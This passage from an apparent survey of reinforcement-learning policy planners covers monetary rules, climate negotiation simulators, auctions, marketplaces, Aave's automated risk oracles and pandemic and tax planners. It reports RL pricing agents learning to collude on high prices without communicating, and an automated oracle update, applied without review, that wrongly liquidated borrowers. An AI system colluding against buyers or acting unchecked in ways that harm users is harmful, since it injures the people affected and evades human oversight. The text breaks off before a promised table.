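Hinterlang and Tänzer's comparison with history is biased towards the learned rule. Training selected that rule for its low loss under one formula in one model. Federal Reserve officials were not minimising that formula, and they worked with preliminary figures that statisticians later revised. A well-trained optimiser should do better in this comparison almost automatically. For example, a linear rule with adjustable coefficients can copy any Taylor rule that uses the same inputs, so with its best coefficients it can't do worse than that Taylor rule in the model.

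Errors in the model can also make the learned rule look better than it is. In the example above, with λ = 0.25, the bank raises its rate by two points and expects its loss to fall from 4 to 2, a cut of 50 per cent. Testing the rule in the model used to train it will always show this cut. But if the rate has only half the assumed effect on inflation, the loss falls to 3.25, a cut of 19 per cent. If inflation takes more than a year to respond, that year's loss rises to 5, whereas it would have stayed at 4 if the bank had done nothing.

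The Lucas critique applies here too. Hinterlang and Tänzer state that their comparison assumes the estimated equations would stay the same under a new rule. But those equations partly reflect what Americans expected of the Federal Reserve between 1987 and 2007, and those expectations would have been different if the Fed had behaved differently.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model* (Chen, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) studies this learning by the public directly, by keeping the interest-rate rule fixed and training a simulated household. The same rule is compatible with two steady inflation rates, one at the target and one in a low-inflation trap. The household learned to settle down even under combinations of tax and interest-rate policy where an older theory of learning says it could not. The paper concludes that an economy may have more possible steady states than economists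 had thought. A planner trained on fixed equations would never encounter this problem.

Rawat reports that Hinterlang and Tänzer also tested their rules in eleven economic models built by other researchers, and that inflation and output varied less than under the Taylor rules. This is the best evidence for their rules. Households and firms in such models usually plan ahead with the bank's rule in mind, so the test partly answers the Lucas critique. However, it compares the rules only with other formulas, not with a committee that can react to a bank failure or a war. The data also end just before the 2008 financial crisis, after which US rates stayed near zero for years.

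Central banks can calculate optimal interest rates without RL. *A primer on optimal policy projections* (Dengler, Gerke and colleagues, 2024) shows how to start from an economic forecast and work out the policy that best meets a stated objective, in models ranging from a textbook example to one with many kinds of household. Central bank economists were therefore already reducing the decision to an optimisation problem, and RL mainly adds a way to search when the economy is too nonlinear for the standard methods. The Bundesbank (2023), Germany's central bank, describes such projections as support for monetary policy deliberations, and a committee still makes the decision.

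### A central bank that is paid for production

Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2024), in *ABIDES-Economist*, present a simulator in which households, firms, a government and a central bank can all learn at the same time. This addresses the complaint that the public in other models does not adapt. The central bank's reward, however, is

−(π − 1.02)² + 0.25Y²

where π is the price level divided by its level a year earlier, so 1.02 means 2 per cent inflation, and Y is the economy's total production.

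The second term is squared, as in a quadratic loss, but it has a plus sign and no target, so more production is always better and each extra unit adds more reward than the last. It also rewards swings in production, which a conventional loss would penalise. Alternating between 9 and 11 units earns an average of 25.25, while a steady 10 units earns 25.

The balance between production and inflation also depends on the units used to measure them. In one of the team's scenarios, two households working full-time at the simulated farm would produce 960 units a quarter, for a production reward of 230,400. If prices doubled within a year, the inflation penalty would be less than 1. The team rescales rewards before training, so the agent may have faced a different balance, but readers can't work out that balance from the published weight of 0.25.

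Real central banks' mandates call for the opposite. The Bundesbank describes the European Central Bank's mandate as primarily to maintain price stability, and a bank with that mandate would normally raise rates when production exceeded what the economy could sustain. Dwarakanath and colleagues took their default settings for the central bank from Hinterlang and Tänzer, who had given output a target, but their central bank's goal is to make output as large as possible rather than keep it steady.

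The team offers the simulator for qualitative analysis, not forecasting, and its two main scenarios concern where people work and how firms set prices. A follow-up, *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents* (2024), keeps the same reward but trains by changing one agent's strategy at a time. Agents trained this way had less to gain by switching strategies than agents trained with the ordinary simultaneous method. This is progress in training the agents to play well, but it doesn't make the central bank's goal more realistic.

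### Climate talks between learning regions

Tariffs raise a different problem because each country sets its own and other countries respond. The main RL simulator in this area, RICE-N, combines tariffs with climate policy. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams et al., 2025) describes its latest version. The team includes Stephan Zheng, who led the work on the AI Economist.

RICE-N divides the world into regions (27 in the version used for a 2023 competition), and each region is a learning agent. In each five-year step, the regions negotiate, and then each one decides how much to save, how far to cut emissions, how much to import from every other region and what tariffs to charge. The simulator calculates production, emissions and temperature, and warming reduces later production. A region's reward depends on its own consumption per person, including imported goods.

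This setup produces free-riding. Suppose there are ten identical regions, and cutting emissions costs a region 3 but brings a benefit of 1 to every region, itself included. If all ten cut, each gains 10 − 3 = 7. A region that stops cutting while the others continue gets 9, so each has a reason to stop, and if they all do, they all get nothing. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes that countries that cut emissions form a club and penalise those that stay out. In the example, any tariff that costs an outsider more than 2 makes joining worthwhile.

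Zhang, Williams and colleagues tested two sets of negotiating rules. Under the first, Basic Club, a region proposes a rate of emission cuts and the others accept or refuse. Those that accept form a club with that rate as their minimum, and the club charges outsiders a tariff proportional to their shortfall. *AI4GCC-Team -- Below Sea Level* (2023), by the competition team that devised the protocol, gives two examples. A club at level 9 charges a tariff of at least 3 on goods from a region in a level-7 club, while a club at level 6 charges at most 2 on goods from a region at level 8. Both figures equal ten minus the exporter's level, so the shortfall seems to be measured from the top of the scale, not from the club's own rate.

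In the other set of rules, Bilateral Negotiation, each region tells every other region what cut it promises and what cut it wants in return. If a region accepts one deal that requires level 3 and another that requires level 5, it has to deliver level 5.

Both protocols significantly reduced warming compared with no negotiation, with a minor drop in production, and spread the cost of cutting emissions more equally. Rawat adds that the climate club sustained itself in the settings tested, and that the two protocols produced clearly different results in the same simulated economy. The second finding is more useful to diplomats because it means the format of the talks matters even when the countries and their interests stay the same.

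According to Rawat, equality is measured by how similar the regions' costs and rates of emission cuts are. Many developing countries would reject that standard, arguing that countries that grew rich by burning coal should cut more. The team itself warns that a uniform border tariff can act as a carbon tax on developing regions unless they receive money or technology in return.

RICE-N also makes promises easier to keep than they are in real life. In the competition version, a region can refuse to sign an agreement, but signing restricts its later actions so that it cannot cheat. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026) removes this restriction, letting countries propose and accept deals without having to comply, and also examines what happens to a country that cuts its effort while the others maintain theirs.

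Results can depend on starting conditions too. Dai (2023), in *Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations*, let RICE-N regions form trading groups that charged outsiders extra tariffs. When the five largest regions started in separate groups, the world warmed over 0.8°C less in a century than when they started in the same group, with almost the same output. But the two scenarios also distributed the smaller regions differently, and Dai writes that the reasons for the result are not yet known.

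### Tariff bargaining with language models

The newest work on tariffs has moved towards language models. In *TradeWar* (2026), by Kong, Yang and Hou, six simulated countries bargain in ordinary language once a year for five years. The simulator converts each signed deal into tariffs and trade shares, then calculates how much the exporters can deliver. The goal has the form of an RL reward. It is the quarterly change in an index of growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and critical supplies. But the agents do not learn by RL. The underlying model stays fixed, and the paper's own agent improves by keeping notes on past deals and partners.

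Counting signed deals is a poor way to judge a negotiator. An agent that only received instructions reached agreement 75 per cent of the time, but its final index was 57.1 out of 100, compared with 68.8 for the note-keeping agent. Over 20 consecutive games, the note-keeping agent's score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, compared with 65.2 for a version that couldn't carry lessons from one game to the next.

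Deals also affect countries that take no part in them. Suppose an importer buys 20, 50 and 30 per cent of a product from three suppliers, then agrees to buy 30 per cent from the first. Under the simulator's rules, the other two suppliers' shares fall to about 44 and 26 per cent.

Each country in TradeWar pursues its own score, but the designers wrote one formula with fixed weights for all six, so a poor country that cared mostly about growth could not give growth more weight. Kong and colleagues state that the score is neither an estimate of welfare nor policy advice.

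### Where the designer's choice lies

A simulated central bank has one assigned goal, and whoever writes its loss function decides how many jobs it will give up to lower inflation by a point. In RICE-N, by contrast, no region receives a reward for a cooler planet as such, and the designer influences the temperature only through the negotiating rules, such as what a region commits to by signing and what outsiders have to pay. This suits international politics better, since countries have different interests and nobody can assign them a common one.

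The designer still needs a standard for judging which rules are best. The Below Sea Level team found that Basic Club gave the best climate results, while a modified version struck the best balance between climate and output. Choosing between them means deciding how much production a cooler climate is worth, which is the same kind of choice as setting λ. Biswas and colleagues made this choice explicit in 2025 with JUSTICE, a 57-region model whose regions, Rawat explains, share a reward with two parts, temperature and world output. They trained policies under 100 different weightings of the two and reported those that no other policy beat on both, leaving the final choice to people.

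RICE-N also treats each region as a single consumer with an average income. A tariff that protects steelworkers but raises car prices for everyone else affects the reward only through that average. In a real country, steelworkers and car buyers both vote, and the government may need a legislature's or court's permission to impose the tariff.

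## Who benefits when software sets the rules of markets and lending protocols?

The tax and interest-rate planners serve a simulated public, but auctions, online marketplaces and lending protocols have owners or operators with their own money at stake. The same training methods can serve either side of a trade.

### Auctions trained for the seller

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidders have no reason to misstate what the item is worth to them. A seller can often earn more by adding a minimum price. Suppose two bidders want a licence, and each values it at anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Without a minimum, the seller earns 0.33 on average and the bidders gain 0.33 between them. With a minimum of 0.5, which maximises the seller's average revenue, the seller earns 0.42, the bidders gain only 0.17, and the licence goes unsold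 a quarter of the time.

Economists solved this single-item problem more than forty years ago, but Tacchetti and colleagues report that the best design for two or more items remains elusive. RegretNet searches for it using neural networks that determine who wins and what they pay. It reproduces the best auction where theory has already identified one, and elsewhere it earns sellers more than earlier designs did. RegretNet isn't strictly RL, but its objective, the seller's revenue, serves the same purpose as a reward function.

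Other researchers have trained networks for the opposite purpose, to return as much of the auctioneer's surplus as possible to the bidders without giving anyone a reason to lie. Auctions that encourage honest bidding and pick the bidder who values the item most tend to leave the auctioneer with a surplus. But a government that awards a licence to build a hospital may care more about finding the right builder than about making money from the bids.

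### Platform rules that protect buyers

Sellers can use learning software too. Many online shops let programs set their prices, and in simulations RL pricing programs often learn to keep prices high together without communicating. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) notes that this probably doesn't break competition law, because the sellers never make an agreement.

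Brero and colleagues trained a planner, acting for the platform, to prevent such collusion. Two simulated sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to supply, and each chooses among five prices up to 2.1. The planner observes the prices and sets a threshold, and the platform shows buyers only the sellers priced at or below it, much as Amazon's "buy box" promotes some offers over others. The planner's reward is consumer surplus, the value buyers get from their purchases minus what they pay.

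The sellers first spend 50,000 steps learning to profit under the current rule, and only then does the planner collect its reward, over 30 steps. After 50 million steps of training, the platform displayed both sellers, and both charged the lowest price above cost, about 1.24. Consumer surplus came close to its maximum of just over 0.94. Planners that collected a reward at every step, while the sellers were still adjusting, did no better than the best existing hand-designed rule.

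Those hand-designed rules show buyers only one seller, which forces the sellers to compete but takes away choice. At a price of 1.24, the paper's formula gives a consumer surplus of 0.94 when buyers see both products and 0.77 when they see only one.

The learned rule could also fail completely. When the team raised the sellers' cost to 1.38, nobody could charge 1.24 without losing money. A planner that had learned one fixed threshold hid every seller who charged more than 1.24, so consumer surplus fell to zero. The team got much better results by letting the threshold depend on the prices on offer and by mixing random prices into training, which exposed the planner to prices it would not normally see.

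This reward ignores the sellers' profits. That is defensible if the aim is to stop collusion, but the simulated sellers have no fixed costs, and a real seller whose price was held this close to unit cost might stop developing products or leave. The reward also omits the platform's own income. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may gain from higher prices, and its owner could train the same planner to maximize commission instead. Brero and colleagues show that a platform could protect buyers with this kind of planner, but a real platform might need an incentive from a regulator to do so.

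### Lending without a bank

Crypto lending tests more directly who benefits, because software already runs most of it. A lending protocol is a set of programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Depositors earn interest on the crypto tokens they put in a pool, and borrowers pay interest on the tokens they take out. The programs can't check anyone's income or take a defaulter to court, so borrowers must first deposit collateral worth more than the loan.

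A protocol parameter called the collateral factor sets how much a borrower can borrow against their collateral. With a factor of 0.8, collateral worth $1,000 supports a loan of up to $800. Suppose someone borrows $750 and the collateral then falls to $900. It now supports only $720, so anyone may liquidate the loan by repaying the $750 and taking collateral worth slightly more, say $787.50 if the bonus is 5 per cent. The protocol gets its money back, and the borrower loses $37.50 to the liquidator. If the collateral falls to $700 before anyone acts, neither the borrower nor a liquidator has a reason to repay, and the protocol has a bad debt.

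A higher collateral factor lets borrowers borrow more against their tokens but exposes the protocol and its depositors to more bad debt. Holders of the protocol's governance tokens usually set it by vote, and those with more tokens get more votes. *Auto.gov* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a January 2021 proposal to raise the liquidation threshold for one token on Aave, the largest lending protocol. The proposal was rejected after three weeks of discussion. The paper also reports that Aave's risk settings often stayed the same while prices and trading volumes changed a great deal.

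### A planner for collateral

Xu and colleagues built a planner to take over such decisions using a deep Q-network, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. The planner can raise, lower or leave unchanged the collateral factors of three pools. One pool holds a form of ether, the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain, another holds a dollar-pegged token, and the third holds an invented token with a much less stable price.

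One simulated user represents all the market's depositors and borrowers. It follows fixed rules and does not learn. For example, it deposits more when the protocol offers better terms than those available elsewhere, and it borrows less after a liquidation. In some runs, it also attacks the protocol by inflating the invented token's price 200-fold and borrowing as much as possible against the token without repaying.

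The reward is the change in the protocol's net position:

N = F + B − S − D

F is the money available in the pools, B is what borrowers owe, S is what the protocol owes depositors, and D is bad debt. The protocol gains when borrowers pay more interest than depositors receive, and it loses when loans go bad.

In the liquidation described above, F rises by 750 and B falls by 750, so the reward is zero. The borrower's loss of $37.50 does not appear anywhere. Xu and colleagues left out the liquidation bonus because it is "a zero-sum game among users", in which the liquidator gains what the borrower loses. This is correct for the protocol's accounts, but the liquidator and the borrower are different people. A rule that regularly moves money from unlucky borrowers to fast traders has winners and losers even if the total stays the same. The simulator represented all users as one, so it could not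 record which users gained or lost.

Borrowers' losses affect the reward indirectly. The simulated user borrows less after a liquidation, which reduces the interest the protocol earns, so the planner can learn to avoid liquidations. In a real market, however, the same reward would not discourage the planner from liquidating a borrower who was about to leave anyway.

Training took about 21 minutes on a laptop. The planner began by changing the factors at random and later changed them rarely, because frequent changes make the simulated user wary. It chose lower factors when attacks were possible, and it usually ended up giving the invented token the lowest one. This behavior is sensible and resembles what people already do on Aave, where more volatile tokens tend to have lower factors.

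The evidence that the planner improves on human governance is weak. Xu and colleagues compared it with a copy of the market in which all three factors stayed at 0.8, and the trained planner finished with a higher net position, with or without attacks. But they show this for selected episodes, and picked each trained example from the top quarter of profitable episodes late in training. A factor of 0.8 is also very generous for a token whose price an attacker can multiply by 200. A human risk manager might have lowered it after the first attack, but in the benchmark it was fixed.

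Xu and colleagues also claim that their model would end the influence of the few people who hold most of the governance tokens. It could end their votes on individual settings, but someone would still have to choose the reward and the simulator and decide when to retrain the planner. A reward based on the protocol's profit is probably close to what large token holders would have chosen themselves.

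### Putting borrowers and depositors into the reward

Qu, Gogol and colleagues (2025), in *From Rules to Rewards*, include the users' interests directly. They trained planners to set interest rates using daily records of Aave's pools for two tokens, one based on ether and one on Bitcoin, from March 2021 to February 2025. The planners learned only from these records and never tried out a rate on anyone. With b for the rate that borrowers pay and s for the rate that depositors receive, the reward is

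R = −α(U − U*)² − βb + βλs − γ[(Δb)² + (Δs)²]

U is the share of deposits out on loan, and U* is its target. The last term penalises sudden changes in either rate.

The planner's reward therefore rises when borrowers pay less and depositors earn more, but on Aave the borrowers' interest pays the depositors. Suppose 80 per cent of deposits are out on loan and the protocol keeps 10 per cent of the interest. Depositors then receive 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the borrowing rate, and the two middle terms add up to −βb(1 − 0.72λ). This part of the reward rises as borrowing gets cheaper if λ is below about 1.4, and as it gets more expensive if λ is above that. The value of λ thus determines which group the reward favours, and Qu and colleagues treat it as a setting to adjust during training.

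Their best planner combined RL with imitation of Aave's past rates. It adjusted rates more often and in finer steps than Aave had, and offered ether depositors a higher median return. It also reacted faster to crises such as the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in November 2022, but those crises were in its training data. Nobody can tell from the records how people would have responded to rates that Aave never charged, or whether the higher returns would therefore have lasted.

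Some of the planner's claimed strengths don't match its reward either. Qu and colleagues say it is better at preventing bad debt, but the reward formula doesn't include bad debt. They also praise its more variable rates, even though the formula penalises them. They do acknowledge that the planner has no hard safety constraints and that its logic is hard to interpret.

### Automation with real borrowers

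Aave has automated many of these settings for real users through services called risk oracles. Chaos Labs, a risk-management company, calculated new values on its own computers and sent them to the blockchain. Nothing published shows that the oracles used RL. Aave DAO's *Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Activation* describes simulations that start when a market reaches a preset level of use. But delegating a setting to a closed formula creates many of the same problems for token holders as delegating it to a learned policy.

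*Aave Generalized Risk Stewards (AGRS) activation*, a proposal by BGD Labs, one of Aave's developers, included a pilot covering only the cost of borrowing ether in one market. Once a day, an oracle would set the main part of the borrowing rate to half a percentage point below the return paid by Lido, a service that rewards people for locking up ether.

This formula favours users who borrow ether to lock it up with Lido. If borrowing costs less than Lido pays, they can post the receipt as collateral and borrow again, a strategy called looping. Chaos Labs described the oracle's purpose as keeping looping profitable and optimising the protocol's revenue. Someone who deposits ether to earn interest might prefer a higher rate.

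Token holders approved the pilot overwhelmingly on 15 November 2024, according to the crypto news outlet Unchained. The contracts on the blockchain let the oracle move the main part of the rate by at most half a point at a time. It then had to wait before the next change, for one day in the original proposal and three days in a later post. Chaos Labs' *Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* (2025) let the oracle adjust caps on deposits and loans by up to 30 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for a human risk manager.

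Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *Chaos Risk Agents* proposed a common framework for all the oracles, including one that managed price caps on collateral. Token holders approved it in November 2025 by 687,360 votes to none.

### What went wrong on 10 March 2026

The collateral was wstETH, a receipt for ether locked up with Lido. Its exchange rate rises slowly as rewards accumulate. An attacker who could make the rate jump could borrow against value that did not exist, so Aave capped the rate it would accept. The cap started from a reference rate on a reference date and grew by a fixed percentage per year.

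Chaos Labs explained the failure in *Post-Mortem*, a report on Aave's forum. The reference rate in the contract, 1.1572, was more than a year old. The oracle tried to replace it with the rate from seven days earlier, about 1.2282, but the contract limited increases to 3 per cent every three days, so the reference rate rose only to 1.1919. The reference date had no such limit and moved to seven days earlier. The new cap, 1.1939, therefore added only a week of growth to a rate that was too low, so Aave valued the collateral about 2.85 per cent below its proper rate.

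According to Rekt's *Aave*, an account from a site that covers crypto failures, the update took effect one block after Chaos Labs' system submitted it, with no review. An error of this size would not hurt most borrowers, but Aave permits much larger loans when the collateral and the borrowed token are closely related, as in looping. Borrowers near the limit on these loans had less than 3 per cent to spare. Liquidators closed positions worth about $26 million across 34 accounts.

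The liquidators also repaid the borrowers' loans, so the borrowers lost only part of the $26 million. Chaos Labs put the gains from the liquidations at about 499 ether, of which 382 came from underpriced collateral and most of the rest from bonuses. *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026), by Aave's other risk contractor, LlamaRisk, later counted 47 wrongful liquidations and put borrowers' losses at about $1.03 million.

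Chaos Labs stressed that Aave had incurred no bad debt. Auto.gov's reward would not have counted the incident as a loss either, because the liquidators had repaid the loans and the protocol's net position was intact. Aave also collected about 13 ether in fees. The reward would have reflected a problem only if borrowers later left the protocol.

People had to decide that the borrowers' losses mattered. Aave recovered 141.5 ether of the liquidators' gains through a refund arrangement, and the compensation plan took up to 345 more ether from the treasury that token holders control. One forum member asked whether Chaos Labs would pay a share. Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for operating the oracle but replied that the treasury would cover the remaining gap.

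### The dispute over closed code

Chaos Labs called the failure a narrow edge case caused by an unusually old reference rate, and pointed to thousands of earlier updates that had caused no harm. LlamaRisk answered that the 3 per cent limit was a known, fixed feature of the contract, and that a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the problem. LlamaRisk's argument is stronger, because this was the first update from a newly deployed agent, and comparing the new cap with the current exchange rate would have caught the error. Chaos Labs later promised to add such a check.

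The limit in the contract worked as written and still contributed to the harm. It restricted how far one number could rise, but not how far the value of someone's collateral could fall. LlamaRisk proposed that Aave work out what would happen if a new agent made the most extreme update its limits allowed, before approving that agent.

LlamaRisk complained more broadly that outsiders could see the values that reached the blockchain but could not audit the code that produced them. It reported that another oracle had lowered a rate setting during a shortage of ether in February 2026, although the published method called for raising it, and had kept it below the stated minimum for more than 125 hours. LlamaRisk had a commercial interest in this dispute, since it later took over its rival's work, and it had supported the Risk Agents framework only months earlier, but neither fact weakens its objection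 to closed code.

On 6 April 2026, Chaos Labs announced that it was leaving Aave. It cited the departure of other core contributors, the extra work and legal exposure from the next version of Aave, and a budget that would not cover its costs even if raised to $5 million, as had been offered. Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, replied that the company had also asked to become the sole risk provider, which he did not support. One forum member complained that Chaos Labs had not mentioned the March liquidations in its long announcement.

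The oracles published no updates after 8 April, so the automation lasted only as long as one company was willing to run it. LlamaRisk and Aave Labs, the company that develops the protocol, took over the updates manually through an account that requires both their signatures. A user worried that this concentrated power and asked what would happen if the two disagreed. LlamaRisk replied that the previous arrangement had also needed two signatures, and that LlamaRisk would recommend changes and Aave Labs would review them.

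In May 2026, token holders renewed LlamaRisk's contract with almost no opposition. The renewal plan includes new automated oracles that Aave would own and outsiders could verify. In June, LlamaRisk proposed replacing one group of price oracles and setting a common risk standard for all collateral (Armada, 2026).

Major changes still go through public proposals, which can put borrowers at risk but at least give people a chance to object before a change takes effect. Wright (2026), in *Narrowing price cushions leave Bitcoin loans vulnerable to 4.7% price dips*, reported on a September proposal to let people borrow up to 81 per cent of the value of Bitcoin-based tokens. Anyone who borrowed the maximum would face liquidation after a price fall of 4.7 per cent, instead of 6.4 per cent. In November, Rocket Pool asked Aave to take its collateral token, rETH, out of a wider LlamaRisk plan and consider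 it separately (EconoTimes, *Rocket Pool Seeks a Separate Aave Risk Review for rETH Token*, 2026).

### Is automation better than a token vote?

Speed is the main argument for automation. Chaos Labs' chief executive, Omer Goldberg, told Unchained that changing a setting used to take four teams an average of 96 hours, and that the oracles cut this to less than a minute. Aave has thousands of settings, so a vote on each change would be impractical. Delay can also hurt users. When the dollar-pegged token USDC lost its peg in March 2023, an automatic pause could have blocked new deposits and loans until the price recovered. Both sides of the dispute partly accept this argument, since LlamaRisk wants to automate many of the same settings again.

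But some settings need speed far more than others. A pause during a crash has to take effect within minutes. The exchange rate behind the March incident normally changes by less than 0.1 per cent a week, so delaying the update by a day would have done little harm and given someone a chance to spot the mistake. *Manual Risk Agents*, another Aave proposal, recommended such a delay for manual changes.

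Defenders of automation can also point out that token votes are a poor form of democracy. If each token carries one vote, a person with 10,000 tokens outvotes 9,999 people with one each, and a borrower who owns none has no vote. Readers can't tell from a result of 687,360 to none how many people took part. The consultancy Tiger Research reports that some believe Aave Labs held the real decision-making power behind these votes.

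This is a fair criticism of token votes, but it supports automation only if the software gives more weight to people those votes leave out. Aave's oracles did not. Token holders approved the oracles and could still remove them, while a contractor whose code they could not read took over daily control. Borrowers without tokens had no formal say before or after the change, and the owners of the 34 accounts depended on the token holders' willingness to compensate them.

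## Do policies learned in a simulated economy hold for real people?

The borrowers on Aave were real people, but nearly all the other planners so far have governed only computer programs. Whether their rules would work on people depends first on the Lucas critique, the objection to forecasting from past data discussed earlier for taxes and interest rates. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people chose their past behaviour with the old policy in mind, so a new policy can change the relations that a forecast relies on.

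Suppose a government has several times cut income tax for a single year, and each time people worked 10 per cent more. Most of that was work they brought forward from the following year, when the old rate returned. An equation fitted to accurate records of these cuts predicts that a permanent cut will raise hours permanently by 10 per cent. But a permanent cut gives nobody a reason to bring work forward, so hours might rise by only 2 per cent.

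### Does it help if the simulated people learn?

Many researchers in this field believe that two-level learning at least partly answers the Lucas critique. *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025), a general framework from the bank JP Morgan, trains simulated people who observe the current policy and adjust to it. The paper argues that this helps mitigate the critique. In the example above, simulated workers who can shift work between years would discover that a permanent cut is different from a temporary one, which an equation fitted to past hours could not do.

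However, the designers still decide what these people want. In ADAGE's tax experiment, a household's reward in each period is

log c − h^(1+ζ) / (1+ζ)

where c is consumption, h is hours worked and ζ controls how quickly extra work becomes unpleasant. Consider a household with this reward that lives on its wages and spends everything left after tax. A higher tax lowers what an extra hour earns, but it also makes the household poorer, so it needs the money more. With a logarithm the two effects cancel exactly, and the household works the same hours at a 60 per cent tax as at 10 per cent. The two workers in the earlier flat-tax example valued every unit of money equally, and they would halve their hours at a 50 per cent tax. Both kinds of household adapt perfectly. They adapt differently because one designer wrote a logarithm and the other didn't. (ADAGE's households also save, so the cancellation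 isn't exact there.)

As in the AI Economist, ADAGE's designers decide what the simulated people can do. Households choose only how much to save and how long to work.

Two-level learning therefore replaces the assumption that past behaviour will continue with the assumption that the utilities and options are right. This is probably an improvement, since people's tastes may well be more stable than their working hours, but someone still has to find out what those tastes are. Evans and colleagues show that their framework can also adjust a simulator's hidden settings until its output matches real data. But a designer could tune either of the two formulas above to give the right hours at the historical tax rate, and their forecasts would differ only when the rate changed, which is when the forecast matters.

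### A pandemic planner fitted to American data

In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, the AI Economist team (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) used real data to apply the same method to the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. Their planner is the federal government, which pays everyone between nothing and about $55 a day and can change the amount every 90 days. Below it, 51 learning governors, one for each state and one for Washington, D.C., each pick one of ten levels of restriction and must wait at least 28 days between changes.

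Fixed equations, which the team fitted to data from 2020, determine how many people catch the virus and how many lose their jobs, so the public doesn't learn. In each state, the transmission rate falls linearly as restrictions tighten, after a delay of 29 days, the lag at which the team found the strongest correlation. Unemployment depends on past changes in the restrictions, whose effect fades over time.

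The team then tested the equations on the first four months of 2021. The equations explained 54 per cent of the variance in unemployment and 35 per cent of the variance in deaths. The tax simulator was never given a real forecasting test like this. Still, any reduction in deaths predicted for the planner's policies depends on equations that left about two thirds of the variance in deaths unexplained.

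The planner and the governors also needed a goal. Each maximises

αH + (1 − α)E

where H is a health index based on deaths and E is an economic index based on output. The team scaled both so that leaving everything open gives H = 0 and E = 1, while closing everything gives the reverse. No American government had published its α, so the team inferred one for each. They ran the real restrictions through the simulator and noted the resulting H and E. They then drew a curve of the form E = (1 − H)^x through that point and the two extremes, and chose the α that makes the point the best one on the curve.

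Suppose a state's real policy gave H = 0.6 and E = 0.7. The curve through that point has x ≈ 0.39, and a small gain in health there lowers the economic index by 0.68 times as much. A government that chose that point must value health 0.68 times as much as the economy, so α is about 0.41.

Inferring the weights from real policy treats every decision as a preference, so a governor who reopened too early because of a bad forecast looks like one who cared less about deaths. It also assumes that the real policy was the best available, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's main result that the AI policies did better. Trott and colleagues use the inferred weights only to make the comparison possible, and they write that anyone using such a system in future should state the priorities first.

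With these weights, the AI policies raised federal welfare by 4.7 per cent and left 33 of the 51 states better off than the real policies did. The simulated governors imposed tighter restrictions at the start and lifted them sooner. Deaths were considerably lower, but average unemployment was higher. The planner had an unfair advantage, because the team trained it on data from all of 2020 and then started it in March of that year.

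The learned policies are also easier to read than the AI Economist's tax schedule. Each input has a visible weight, so anyone can see that more infections push a state towards tighter restrictions and more vaccinations push it towards looser ones. The weights also showed that restrictions loosened just because time had passed, and the team suggests a practitioner might want to remove this effect.

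The simulator is vulnerable to the Lucas critique because it assumes that a given level of restriction always has the same effect. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that real people may comply less as they tire of the rules. The correlation behind the equations could also mislead. When deaths rose in 2020, many people stayed at home whether or not they were ordered to, so a simulator that includes only the orders may overstate their effect. The team tested what happens if restrictions affect transmission up to 15 per cent more or less than estimated, and unemployment up to 50 per cent more or less. The AI policies kept their lead in most cases, but the test did not cover effects that weaken over time.

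### Ten thousand households

*TaxAI* (Mi, Xia and colleagues, 2024), the larger tax simulator mentioned earlier, has up to 10,000 households that learn, compared with ten in the AI Economist. It builds on the Bewley-Aiyagari model, a standard economic model in which households save to protect themselves against unpredictable changes in their earning power. A firm employs the households, an intermediary invests their savings, and the government taxes income and wealth and decides how much to spend.

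Mi and colleagues calibrated the households' starting position largely to a 2022 survey of American family finances, but a utility formula much like ADAGE's determines how the households respond.

They compared nine approaches: no taxes, a genetic algorithm and seven RL methods. These are some of the results with 100 households when the government's goal was social welfare:

| Approach | Years the economy lasted | Social welfare | Output per person (millions) |
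|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 1 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Genetic algorithm | 200 | 6.9 | 12 |
| MADDPG (RL) | 204 | 1,345 | 1.0 |
| HATRPO (RL) | 300 | 1,945 | 17 |
| BMFAC (RL) | 293 | 3,722 | 2.8 |

The first row is a poor baseline for life without taxes because its economy ends after one year. Output per person differs seventeenfold between two RL methods that had the same goal in the same economy. The households in this benchmark learn too, so a difference between rows may come from how they learned to work and save as much as from the taxes. Real households don't learn by any of these seven methods, so a simulator of this kind also has to assume how people learn, and that assumption apparently has a large effect on the results.

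RL's advantage also depends on the goal. All seven RL methods beat the genetic algorithm on welfare, but the genetic algorithm beat four of them on output per person. When the government's goal was output and there were only ten households, the genetic algorithm produced more than five times as much as the best RL method. Scale is the better argument for RL here, because the genetic algorithm gave no result with 1,000 households or more, though only two of the RL methods could handle 10,000.

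Mi and colleagues report that some households learned "tax evasion", but households in this simulator can't hide income. They pay less tax by working and consuming less, which is closer to the legal tax gaming of the AI Economist's workers.

### A language model as the planner

Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legislative Models*, asked whether governing a simulated economy requires an RL planner. They first replaced everything the AI Economist's planner observed, such as workers' coins and market prices, with constants, and it did just as well. The planner could no longer adjust its taxes to the state of the economy, so rates that ignored the economy must have been good enough. The original experiments didn't show how much of the gain required RL. This result comes from only three runs, but it suggests that an ordinary search for good fixed rates might have found most of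 that gain.

They then used a language model as the planner. It receives a description of the problem in words, plus a list of the policies it has tried and how each turned out, and it proposes the next one. Its internal weights never change. The team tested two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, in three small games whose players are RL agents:

- In Harvest, seven players pick apples that grow back more slowly if they pick too many, and the planner taxes large harvests.
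- In Clean Up, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a river, and the planner sets rewards for cleaning and picking.
- In Escape Room, two of five players must pull a lever, at a cost to themselves, so that the others can leave, and the planner can pay them to do it.

The table gives each planner's final score and the number of steps it needed. The last column shows a simple learner that mostly repeats the best policy so far and occasionally tries another at random.

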